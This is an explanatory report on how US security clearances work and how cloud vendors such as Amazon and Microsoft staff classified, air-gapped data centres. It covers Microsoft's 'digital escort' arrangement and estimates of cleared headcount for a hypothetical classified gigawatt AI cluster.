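# Staffing isolated computing sites with security-cleared vendor personnel

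## What a clearance is and why isolated computing sites need cleared staff

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information, up to a stated level. In the United States, clearance holders include soldiers, civil servants and employees of government contractors. Governments keep their most sensitive data in computing sites that have no connection to the public internet, and they pay commercial cloud companies to operate some of these sites. A vendor that operates such a site has to find people who can do the technical work and hold the right clearance.

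AI could make this hiring problem much larger. AI companies now build computing sites that draw a gigawatt of electricity, enough for several hundred thousand chips. If a government wanted one of them run like its classified sites, many of the technicians and engineers inside would need clearances too. Whether enough such people exist depends partly on the rules for who may apply for a clearance, who decides, and who can never qualify.

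### Levels, compartments and polygraphs

The US system has three clearance levels, based on how much harm a leak would do. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer written for Congress, gives the official definitions: a leak of Confidential information would cause "damage" to national security, a leak of Secret information "serious damage", and a leak of Top Secret information "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance covers its own level and anything below it. Cloud vendors' classified sites hold Secret or Top Secret data, so the Confidential level hardly matters to them.

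Top Secret is the highest of the three clearance levels, though people often talk as if there were a fourth. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as a designation that lets Top Secret holders see particular material held in separate compartments. Most of this material concerns intelligence sources and methods. *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets separate personnel standards for SCI, and an engineer with a plain Top Secret clearance needs further government approval to work with it. Job advertisements write the combination as TS/SCI. Special access programs, some of which may be at the Secret level, add similar restrictions around especially sensitive projects.

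Some agencies also want a polygraph, or lie-detector test. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) defines the two kinds that matter for hiring:

- The counterintelligence-scope polygraph covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaking or removing classified information, foreign contacts that the person did not report, and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems.
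- The expanded-scope polygraph, which many people still call "full-scope", covers all of that and adds criminal conduct, drug involvement and lying on security forms.

Each agency head decides whether to use the polygraph, so the requirement depends on the customer. Two vendors running nearly identical Top Secret sites could face quite different hiring problems if only one of them serves an agency that polygraphs everybody. An agency must accept another agency's test, but only if the type and age of the test match its own requirement. A technician who passed the counterintelligence version has to take another test for a customer that requires the expanded one. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, says that the average decision takes much longer for jobs with polygraph, medical or psychological screening.

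### Eligible and in access

The everyday phrase "has a clearance" covers two categories in official figures: people who are eligible, meaning they have passed vetting, and people in access, who also hold a job that currently uses the clearance.

The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the rules for companies. A contractor may show classified information to an employee only if the government has found the employee eligible at the right level, the employee has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the employee has a "need-to-know", meaning that the job requires that information. A database engineer with a Top Secret clearance therefore may not see Top Secret information that the job doesn't require.

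When a contract ends, the employer ends the person's access, but the favourable eligibility decision can stay on file. If the same employee later joins another classified project, the company may be able to restore access without a new investigation, provided the old one is recent and thorough enough and no damaging information has emerged.

About 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million were in access, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. Those numbers come from the Department of War, the current name of the Department of Defense. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) notes that the department's data include people who have left but remain eligible, and omit four intelligence agencies that the department oversees, including the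 National Security Agency (NSA). This omission matters when counting staff for Top Secret computing, because intelligence agencies are obvious customers for it.

### Why nobody can apply alone

An engineer can get a clearance only if a government agency or a cleared company sponsors the application, and the sponsor must have a job that requires one. According to the *FAQs* that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) writes for company security officers, the company decides which positions need a clearance and at what level, and the government decides whether the person gets it. A contractor cannot revoke a clearance either.

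A company can start the process before a new hire's first day, but only after making a written offer and receiving a written acceptance. Under the current regulation, the job must begin within 45 days of the decision, though DCSA's answers still give the older figure of 30.

The eCFR rules require contractors to limit clearance requests to the minimum the work needs and forbid using them to build up a "cache" of cleared employees. A vendor that expects to win a contract for a huge classified cluster in two years therefore cannot have a thousand technicians vetted now and hold them in reserve. The vendor also cannot sponsor its subcontractors' employees. If an outside firm maintains the cooling plant and its people need clearances, that firm must request them itself, so it must also be a cleared company.

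Companies go through their own vetting. The regulation calls the result an "entity eligibility determination", but it is usually called a facility clearance. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for this itself either. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, on the ground that it needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Sponsorship can begin as early as the bidding stage, so a company does not have to win classified work first.

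To qualify for a facility clearance, the company must be organised under US or tribal law and located in the United States or its territories. It needs a record of honest dealing, and foreign owners must not have so much influence over it that its access to classified information would harm the national interest. Its senior manager, the facility security officer who runs its security programme, and the official in charge of watching for insider threats each need a personal clearance. Until the company has its facility clearance, no employee may see classified information on its behalf, even one who already has a personal clearance. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises.

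### The citizenship rule

Clearances go to US citizens, and naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country. The employer must verify citizenship from original documents or certified copies. A permanent resident does not qualify, however long they have lived in the country.

The exception is the limited access authorization. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* stresses that this is not a clearance. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one named programme or project, and ends when that work ends. The applicant still undergoes the type of investigation the government uses for Top Secret. The eCFR text reserves the authorization for rare cases where a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. Even then, it does not give access to intelligence information or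 communications security material, which includes the codes and equipment that protect government networks.

The exception might help a company bring in one foreign specialist for a Secret project, but it doesn't help with filling shifts or with any work at a Top Secret site. An AI company that recruits researchers and engineers worldwide would have to keep its non-citizen staff out.

### Who runs the system

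Over 100 departments and agencies take part in clearing people, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for Congress.

DCSA, part of the Department of War, carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. It also decides many contractor cases and runs a continuous vetting service, which automatically checks people after they are cleared. About two dozen other agencies can conduct investigations, including several intelligence agencies that investigate their own staff.

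As Security Executive Agent, the Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy and oversees how agencies apply it. The polygraph directive is one of the policies the Director has issued in that role.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the government's human resources agency. Its director sets the standards for judging whether someone is suitable for government work, which is a separate decision from granting a clearance. The director also sets the standards for the credentials that let people into buildings and networks. OPM used to run most background investigations too. According to the Congressional Research Service, that work moved to a new bureau inside OPM in 2016 and then to the Department of Defense in 2019.

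These offices meet in the Performance Accountability Council, which an executive order created in 2008 to push through reforms of the whole vetting system. A senior official of the White House budget office chairs it, and the other principals are the Director of National Intelligence, the OPM director and the Department of War's under secretary for intelligence and security. Since 2018 the council has led a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, and its quarterly reports are the main public source of figures on how the system is doing.

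### Old tiers and new tiers

Those reports can confuse a newcomer, because the government is partway through renaming its investigations. The older system had five tiers. The new one has three. *Personnel Vetting Basics* and the Interior Business Center's *The Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards* match them up in the same way:

| Older tier | New tier | Jobs and access covered |
|---|---|---|
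| Tier 1 | Low | Low-risk jobs with no national security role |
| Tier 2 | Moderate | Moderate-risk public trust jobs |
| Tier 3 | Moderate | Confidential, Secret and "L" access |
| Tier 4 | High | High-risk public trust jobs |
| Tier 5 | High | Top Secret, SCI and "Q" access |

Public trust jobs carry responsibility but involve no classified information. "L" and "Q" are access categories for nuclear weapons work.

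The relevant rows for classified computing sites are the old Tier 3, which leads to a Secret clearance, and the old Tier 5, which leads to Top Secret. The new labels are less specific. A count of "high" investigations can include people in public trust jobs who will never hold a clearance, so it doesn't measure the number of Top Secret applicants.

The two vocabularies will overlap for a while. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) records that in April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards. The council expects every investigating agency to offer the new products by the end of September 2027.

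### Why isolation means people on site

Engineers do much of the skilled work for an ordinary cloud data centre remotely. An engineer in another city can log in, read error messages, restart a failed program or install an update, while the local staff mostly handle the hardware. If the site is cut off from the internet, that engineer can no longer reach it from a normal office. Someone inside has to bring in and load updates, and work out why a rack of servers keeps failing. The company's best expert on the fault may be unable even to see the logs. Jobs that one remote team could do for dozens of sites now need people at the isolated site, or at another secure location on the same closed network.

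Many of these people need clearances even though they have no interest in the data. The eCFR text defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a worker can have access without reading any of it. The rules also cover work that requires no classified knowledge if reasonable physical measures cannot stop the worker from seeing or overhearing some. A technician who swaps a failed drive or stands in front of an administrator's screen can easily fall under this rule. The alternative is to have a cleared escort watch an uncleared worker throughout the job, but that means finding another cleared person.

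By default, no US law requires a clearance to train a commercial AI model or to work in the data centre that trains it. The contractor rules cover the government's classified information, and a company's model does not become classified just because it is valuable or dangerous.

The government may yet ask for clearances in narrower areas. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA was weighing rules that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. Those rules would concern one field of research, not running computing sites. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not released its federal framework for AI models as of October, so outsiders cannot check it for staffing terms.

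For now, cleared staff become a question only if someone decides to run a gigawatt cluster as a classified site or to a similar standard. If the customer is a government, the usual sponsorship rules can work. A company acting alone has no classified contract and therefore no sponsor, so under the ordinary rules it could not get its technicians cleared and would have to vet them itself. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for risk-based vetting at US AI labs, partly because it would let the labs keep hiring foreign researchers whom a citizenship rule would exclude.

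## How cloud vendors staff classified regions today

Amazon and Microsoft run classified regions for the US government, which are groups of isolated data centres that the government has approved for Secret or Top Secret data. Both companies openly advertise many of the jobs there, usually listing the duties, clearance, location and pay. The advertisements are good evidence of how a vendor divides up the work, but it is hard to estimate staff numbers from them because one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

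### Amazon's jobs, one by one

Amazon Web Services calls its isolated regions the Amazon Dedicated Cloud. Amazon's recruiting page *Data Center Infrastructure and Network Operations* names the US intelligence community as the customer. The networks are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, and run at several classification levels.

In May 2026, ClearanceJobs' *Top Secret / SCI Clearance Jobs at Amazon* listed 148 vacancies. The most recent included technicians in Colorado, Maryland and Texas, a logistics manager, a health and safety manager, customer service staff in Virginia, and a technician who only takes old equipment out of service. Some of the 148 had no connection to classified regions, such as one for a Spanish-speaking specialist in Amazon's satellite broadband business.

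**Hardware technicians** install and cable server racks, find faults and remove old machines. Amazon's *Data Center Technician* (2026), an advertisement for the night shift in Laurel, Maryland, requires no more education than a high school diploma or a basic IT certificate. But the candidate must be a US citizen who already holds a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph, which is much harder to get.

**Power and cooling technicians** look after the standby generators, switchgear, battery backup, pumps and air handlers. They walk the building taking readings and respond when something trips. Amazon's advertisement for an *Engineering Operations Technician, ADC InfraOps DCEO* in San Antonio, Texas, lets the new hire get the clearance later but requires at least four years of relevant experience. For the same job in Jessup, Maryland, applicants must already have the clearance and polygraph but need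 only two years of experience, and the pay is almost the same. Two advertisements don't prove a policy, but Amazon seems willing to accept less experience from people who are already cleared.

The manager above these technicians can also qualify later. Amazon wants someone in Jessup to run round-the-clock teams and keep the equipment working 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Amazon's *Cleared Data Center Electrical Engineer, Field Engineering* describes an engineering post in San Antonio that involves reviewing the designs of new data centres and investigating why equipment failed.

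Clearance terms vary most for **network engineers**. For one post with a June 2026 deadline, Amazon offered to sponsor the new hire for a clearance after the start date. For its *Network Development Engineer* post, Amazon requires a Top Secret clearance on the first day, with SCI and the polygraph to follow. In the summer of 2026, it advertised a third post, for a network infrastructure engineer who checks cabling and manages the cabling vendors, and required all three up front.

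Reliability engineers keep the cloud's software running. For a job in Jessup, Amazon asks for three years of experience running Linux or Windows systems and a current TS/SCI clearance, and the engineer takes a polygraph after starting. A similar job in nearby Annapolis Junction covers the service that directs traffic to the right machines and other services that protect the region from attack. Amazon wants applicants for that job to have already taken the polygraph, and it expects the team to be on call day and night.

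**The site security manager** directs the guards, controls classified material, writes the plans for moving it, and takes part in security audits. Amazon requires a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph from the first day.

The table sets out the terms of these Amazon posts where the company gave them.

| Job | Place | Clearance on the first day | Hours | Posted pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware technician | Laurel, MD | TS/SCI with polygraph | Shifts longer than 8 hours; nights | $33–$58 an hour |
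| Power and cooling technician | San Antonio, TX | Not needed yet | 12-hour shifts, alternating 3- and 4-day weeks | $37–$65 an hour |
| Power and cooling technician | Jessup, MD | TS/SCI with polygraph | 12-hour shifts, alternating 3- and 4-day weeks | $36–$63 an hour |
| Power and cooling manager | Jessup, MD | Not needed yet | Oversees 24-hour teams | $153,200–$254,500 a year |
| Network engineer | Not given | Not needed yet | On-call rotation | Not given |
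| Reliability engineer | Jessup, MD | TS/SCI; polygraph later | Not given | $116,900–$167,400 a year |
| Service engineer | Annapolis Junction, MD | TS/SCI with polygraph | On call day and night | $89,200–$185,000 a year |
| Site security manager | Jessup, MD | TS/SCI with polygraph | On call after hours | $91,800–$196,300 a year |

The hardware technician's hourly rate comes to between $69,000 and $121,000 over a standard 2,080-hour year, before overtime. The widest pay bands cover every labour market in the country, so a Maryland hire wouldn't necessarily be paid near the top.

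All of these people eventually need a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph, but Amazon seems willing to hire for some skilled and senior posts before the clearance is granted. If it hires an uncleared network engineer, for example, it has to find other work for that person in the meantime, possibly for months. Hardware technicians work almost entirely inside the building, so Amazon wants people who are already cleared to enter it.

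A single clearance may not be enough, because in several notices Amazon also requires a "commensurate clearance" from each agency the employee works for. A technician could therefore be working at one customer's site while waiting for approval at another's.

### Microsoft, Google and Oracle

Microsoft's equivalent is its US Government Airgap team. ClearanceJobs' *Unspecified Clearance Jobs at Microsoft Corporation* listed 95 vacancies of various kinds for cleared staff in early September 2026. The airgap posts were in Virginia, Maryland, Texas and Wyoming. The roles closely match Amazon's: hardware technicians, "critical environment" technicians for power and cooling, logistics staff, project managers and security managers.

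Microsoft includes the required clearance in its job titles. Titles for posts in Annapolis Junction and San Antonio included "Poly", for polygraph, while those in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and Manassas, Virginia, included only "Top Secret". The requirements probably differ because the sites serve different customers. A vendor with both kinds of site has an advantage in hiring because it can place cleared people who have never taken a polygraph.

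Microsoft pays a hardware technician in Fauquier County, Virginia, $26.92 to $47.60 an hour. The job requires an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph and at least one year of experience supporting IT equipment. Microsoft checks the clearance before making an offer. The technician must also pass the company's own background check on joining and every two years afterwards. Like Amazon, Microsoft staffs the night shift, with a dedicated technician in Annapolis Junction.

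Microsoft's more senior posts pay about as much as Amazon's. Microsoft offered $102,100 to $202,200 for a site reliability engineer in Reston, Virginia, and up to $234,700 for a senior one. A regional security operations manager in Annapolis Junction could earn between $116,900 and $203,600.

Much less is public about Google and Oracle, which also sell cloud services to the federal government. Their classified work presumably needs the same trades under the same clearance rules, but their pay and shift patterns may differ from Amazon's and Microsoft's.

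### Who writes the software and who runs it

The developers who write a cloud service usually build it for customers everywhere, and they don't need a clearance to write code that contains no classified information. Cleared engineers then install the service in the isolated regions and keep it running. For the team in Annapolis Junction, Amazon lists three main duties besides being on call:

- keeping the software in the isolated regions level with the commercial version
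- setting up the team's services in new isolated regions
- telling the teams that own the services how they are behaving inside

Vendors staff AI services the same way. In the job posting *ADC Engineer II, AI/ML ADC*, Amazon seeks engineers to deploy three products in air-gapped regions: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; SageMaker, which they use to build and train their own; and Rekognition, which analyses images.

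This arrangement lets a vendor employ far fewer cleared people. A large cloud company has thousands of developers, many of them abroad or without US citizenship, and nearly all of them can work without a clearance. However, these developers can't look at the system when something breaks.

Amazon doesn't publish its procedure for hardware faults, but the sequence is fairly clear from its job descriptions. If a server fails, a hardware technician goes to the rack, runs tests and replaces the faulty part. If the technician can't find the cause, the problem goes to a more senior engineer. A ClearanceJobs listing for one such post in San Antonio describes it as the "primary escalation point" for the region's technicians.

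The cleared engineers who maintain a service handle its software faults. They look for patterns in the logs and try to repair the fault with the tools they have. Amazon expects engineers on the team for Route 53, its domain name service, to deploy software and troubleshoot its failures themselves.

A flaw in the code itself is hard to fix because the engineer inside has to describe it to the developers outside without revealing anything classified. The engineer may not be able to share even an error log, since it can contain the customer's data. The developers presumably try to reproduce the fault on an ordinary system, write a fix and send it in with a later release. If the fix fails, they have to repeat the process.

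A good cleared engineer can shorten this a lot by knowing what evidence to collect. That helps explain why Amazon wants people who can program and analyse logs, even though their job on paper is to run software somebody else wrote. This skill also makes these engineers harder to replace than the word "operator" suggests.

Some cleared software engineers can work outside the data centre. Amazon's network teams maintain remote access to the regions from "secure operations facilities", so an engineer in a protected office can work on servers elsewhere. This gives the vendor some freedom to put software jobs where cleared people already live, but the technicians who replace failed drives or restart generators have to work on site.

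Microsoft also employs some cleared developers. Its *Software Engineer II* posting requires an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph and two years of engineering experience. Several of the software vacancies in September 2026 were in Redmond, Washington, where the company has its headquarters. A cleared developer can examine a fault directly and fix the code, but few software engineers hold the required clearance.

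Both companies want fewer people touching the systems. Amazon asks its Route 53 engineers to reduce "the need for human involvements" through automation, and its reliability team in Jessup builds tools that take routine work away from other teams. Such automation is useful in any cloud, but more so in a classified region, where every manual task needs a cleared person.

### Where the cleared staff come from

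A vendor that requires an active clearance on the first day can recruit from only a few groups. Candidates are probably leaving the armed forces or working for a government agency or another contractor.

The military is an obvious source of staff because it trains people in the right trades and clears many of them. In its Jessup advertisement for power and cooling technicians, Amazon lists dozens of military job codes that it considers a match, drawn from the four largest services. These cover Navy electricians and mechanics, some of whom ran nuclear reactors on ships and submarines. Amazon's *Transition to a cleared career at AWS* is aimed more broadly at anyone with an active Top Secret clearance and skills in IT, heating and cooling, mechanical or electrical work.

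Amazon will also train people who have the clearance but lack the skills. In October 2025 it advertised a paid programme in San Antonio, with classroom and on-the-job training, for people who held a TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph. Graduates become hardware technicians and work shifts that include nights, weekends and holidays. The posted pay was $62,500 to $139,700 a year. For this job, at least, Amazon evidently finds it easier to teach someone to repair servers than to get a server technician cleared.

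The vendors also compete with other contractors for cleared staff. A facility manager named Will says on Amazon's recruiting page that the job lets him keep his clearance as a civilian, and that he "didn't want to move from contract to contract". Amazon chose the testimonial to attract applicants, but his motive is believable, because a cloud company with long-running sites can offer steadier work than a contractor whose projects end. Amazon also offers signing bonuses and stock on top of salary.

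Hiring people who already hold clearances makes sense for one company, but nationally it mostly moves them between employers. If Amazon hires a technician from a defence contractor, the contractor then has a vacancy. Recruiting from the military is a little different, since a departing sailor's clearance would otherwise go unused, but a cloud vendor can't control how many people with suitable trades leave the services each year. To increase the number of cleared workers, it has to sponsor new people and wait for their clearances.

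### Escorts on site

A vendor can use people without clearances for some of the work if escorts accompany them. Every data centre occasionally needs outside specialists, for instance to service a chiller or pull new cable, and a contractor that sends a different mechanic each time may not have any with clearances.

Federal guidance that predates the cloud, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends an escort for maintenance workers who lack the right clearance or aren't US citizens. The escort should be fully cleared, authorised to use the system and "technically qualified", and is there to stop the workers from seeing sensitive information on a screen or through the equipment.

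Amazon's power and cooling technicians supervise contractors who do servicing and preventive maintenance, and its network infrastructure engineers manage cabling vendors. The job advertisements don't specify whether those contractors hold clearances. If a contractor is uncleared, the supervising employee would have to escort them and could do little other work, so a two-day repair by one uncleared mechanic would occupy a cleared technician for two days.

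A technician escorting a mechanic can usually follow what the mechanic is doing. Microsoft extended escorting to remote software work, which the escorts often could not follow.

### Microsoft's "digital escorts"

In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China and other countries for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers weren't allowed to work on the systems directly, so Microsoft paired them with US-based "digital escorts" who held security clearances.

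In a typical session, an engineer abroad took on a support request, and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs, and sent the commands. The escort entered them into the government system, often by copying and pasting.

Many escorts worked for staffing companies. An escort who spoke anonymously said that one of these, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who together handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. The company's January 2025 advertisement listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have". In a later podcast about the investigation, ProPublica said the advertised pay was $18 to $28 an hour. Amazon's lowest rate for a cleared hardware technician is well above that. The reporters found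 more than 100 people online who had worked as escorts or for Insight Global, most of them recently out of the military.

None of the systems that ProPublica identified were classified. Microsoft used the escorts for data at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive categories below classified, which include material that directly supports military operations. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, confirmed that escorts worked "in select unclassified environments". ProPublica found soon afterwards that Microsoft had also used China-based engineers to maintain systems at the departments of Justice, Treasury and Commerce.

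#### Why the arrangement existed

The Defense Department required anyone handling this data to be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident, but Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered that too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort idea, said it let the company reach the market faster.

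Microsoft began using the escort scheme around June 2016, when it won federal approval to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information. It first hired the escorts through contacts from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

#### What was wrong with it

The engineers generally knew far more about the systems than the escorts supervising them. An escort could stop an engineer from opening a customer's files, but often couldn't tell whether a command did what the engineer claimed. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. The tasks varied so much that learning on the job didn't help much.

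Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said it didn't prevent bad acts but did create a recording and a witness. He also thought an engineer could do only limited damage. His argument has some force for carelessness or an ordinary rogue employee, who might fear getting caught, but less for a foreign intelligence service, which may accept later discovery if it gets what it wants first. Chinese law gives the authorities broad powers to demand data, and experts told ProPublica that a citizen or company there would struggle to refuse.

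ProPublica established a serious weakness in the supervision of escorted engineers. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the NSA, said he would see such access as extremely valuable if he were a spy. He was judging the opportunity, and whether anyone exploited the weakness is unknown. Nobody has shown publicly that an escorted engineer attacked a US system.

People involved had warned of problems for years. A former employee in cybersecurity strategy opposed the plan before it began, and a project manager who helped recruit the first escorts doubted the pay would attract people able to do the job. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him, decided the matter belonged with the agency's managers, and closed the case.

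#### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that the escorts had the right clearances and training. It also cited an internal request review process called Lockbox, automated code checks, and monitoring. These safeguards could catch some of what an escort missed, but the company wouldn't explain in detail how Lockbox worked.

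Microsoft also maintained that it had told the government, but this claim is less well supported. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. Several paragraphs under the heading "Escorted Access" explain that a screened operator accompanies "non-screened personnel", but the plan does not mention foreign engineers, China, or that a staffing company might employ the escort. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

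Microsoft disclosed that it used escorts but left out the detail officials would have cared about most, and the officials didn't ask about it. When ProPublica first enquired, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen colleagues and couldn't find one who knew about the practice. John Sherman, the Defense Department's former chief information officer, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

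#### What the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on Defense Department cloud systems within days of the first article. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to the company, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. The letter was a fairly mild penalty, much less serious than the formal notice that can lead to the end of a contract. The department has since declined to comment on whether the investigation found anything.

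According to ProPublica, rules introduced in September allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems under escort. Escorts must be technically qualified in the code or technology they supervise, and the vendor must keep logs that record the identities of the escort and the foreign engineer, the engineer's country of origin, every command and every changed setting.

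Congress then put the ban into the annual defence policy act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ban applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and covers both direct and indirect access. The act also required a briefing to the defence committees by June 2026 and annual briefings for the next three years, ProPublica reported.

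Summaries of the law differ on whom it excludes. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a market analysis for contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen who works in Seattle would be barred only under the first description, and an American who works in Shanghai only under the second, so a cautious vendor would exclude both.

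The Defense Department did not end remote escorting altogether. Hegseth had written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain the department's systems, but the department later said that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk for some infrastructure support, depending on their nationality and with "view-only" access.

The requirement that escorts be technically qualified may matter more to staffing than the ban on particular countries. Microsoft's system was cheap because the company could hire escorts for their clearances and leave the expertise to the engineers they escorted. An escort who can judge an engineer's commands needs much of the same knowledge and probably expects similar pay, so a vendor might do better to hire that person as an engineer. In a classified AI cluster, escorts could still help with occasional visits by outside specialists, but they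 would be a poor substitute for cleared engineers in daily operations.

### An allied case: Australia

Other governments that want a classified cloud have to find staff within their own clearance systems. In July 2024 Australia announced that Amazon would build it a Top Secret cloud through a local subsidiary for about A$2 billion over ten years. Australia does its own vetting and normally clears only its own citizens, though an agency can waive the citizenship rule in exceptional cases. Amazon can reuse its US designs, software and operating methods, but it can't simply transfer its cleared technicians from Maryland. It will have to recruit most of the workforce in a country with about a twelfth of the US population.

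## Deciding which jobs need a clearance and counting the people

A one-gigawatt classified AI cluster would need the same trades as the classified cloud regions Amazon and Microsoft run today. No operator appears to have published a staffing plan for one, so this section estimates the headcount. The estimate sorts the jobs into four access zones, counts the working positions in each, and checks the total against what operators expect to employ at commercial sites of similar size. Many of the inputs are assumptions. All are shown so that readers can change them and redo the sum.

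### Sorting the jobs by access

What a person could reach is a better guide to whether they need a clearance than their job title. A technician might work on servers that hold the model or on a generator two hundred metres away. *People risks for users*, guidance from NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, lists the lack of a "role-based risk assessment" among the things that leave a data centre open to insiders. At an AI cluster, nearly everybody falls into one of four zones, based on what they could reach.

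**Weights and management networks.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Administrators control the machines through the management networks. Reliability engineers, network engineers, storage administrators and the people who load software updates can reach the whole cluster from a keyboard.

Even a search for broken hardware can involve examining a model's weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta investigated a chip that was silently corrupting data. The engineers found that 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped in value, and traced them to the faulty machine.

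Hardware technicians, cabling crews, parts handlers, cleaners and guards who patrol indoors can touch the machines in the server halls, even if they have no password. Any of them could pocket a drive or plug in a device. Training jobs regularly save copies of a model to storage, so a discarded drive may hold part of the model.

**Power and cooling plant.** The people who run the generators, switchgear, chillers and pumps can shut the cluster down or damage it, but they can't read its data if the plant is outside the data halls.

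The plant and the server halls overlap, because both electricity and coolant have to reach the chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre where each rack of AI chips comes with two racks of cooling equipment, and where the last set of power panels feeds the racks directly. Technicians who maintain that equipment have to work in the server halls, so they belong in that zone whatever their job title.

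**Outer perimeter.** Gate guards, receptionists, delivery staff, groundskeepers and some office workers never need to enter a hall or the plant.

### Three rules for whom to clear

A customer could draw the line in at least three places.

- **Clear everyone.** Nobody works on the site without a clearance. This is the easiest rule to enforce, since a guard only has to check one thing.
- **Clear the inner zones.** Everyone who can reach the weights, the management networks or the server halls needs a clearance. Plant and perimeter staff go through ordinary background checks, and locked doors keep them out of the halls.
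- **Clear a core and escort the rest.** Only the people with access to weights and management networks need clearances for their own work. Uncleared technicians may work in the halls while cleared escorts watch them.

Clearing everyone may conflict with the US contractor rules, under which companies should request no more clearances than the work needs. Clearing a groundskeeper who never comes near classified information would be hard to justify. Current practice still leans towards clearing widely, since Amazon's power and cooling technicians in Maryland need the same clearance as its hardware technicians. A customer might want this because it fears sabotage, or because those technicians enter the data halls.

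The escort rule looks like the cheapest in clearances, but that depends on how many people one escort can watch. Suppose *U* uncleared people work in the halls and each escort can watch *r* of them:

cleared people = core staff + *U* ÷ *r*

If each escort watches one uncleared technician, the site needs as many clearances as it would if it cleared the technicians themselves, and it pays two people for each job. If each escort watches two, the site needs one fewer clearance for each escort it employs. Escorting becomes attractive only when each escort watches three or four technicians.

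A crew of ten pulling cable along one row could share an escort. But repairs come up all over the site at all hours, and one or two technicians handle each, so repair work probably needs close to one escort per technician.

### From posts to employees

A post that somebody must fill day and night runs for 8,760 hours a year, far more than one person works:

employees = posts × 8,760 ÷ hours worked per employee a year

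If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, each round-the-clock post takes about 4.9 employees. Amazon's alternating three- and four-day weeks of 12-hour shifts average 42 hours a week, or 2,184 a year, before subtracting holidays, sickness and training. The 1,800 figure therefore allows for 32 missed shifts a year, which is fairly generous. Each post needs only 4.4 employees at 2,000 hours each, but 5.5 at 1,600.

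The number of buildings can matter more than the hours. Ardestani and colleagues' data centre spreads 150 megawatts over five buildings of about 30 megawatts each, so a gigawatt would fill 33 buildings of that size. The Abilene campus in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, has a similar amount of equipment in eight buildings. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and public filings, put the site's computing equipment at 824 megawatts in November 2026.

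If the customer requires two technicians in every building at all times, so that nobody is ever alone with the machines, eight buildings need 16 posts and 78 employees. Thirty-three buildings need 66 posts and 321 employees, even if the chips fail no more often. A customer can therefore reduce the number of clearances needed by asking for a few large buildings.

### How much repair work a gigawatt brings

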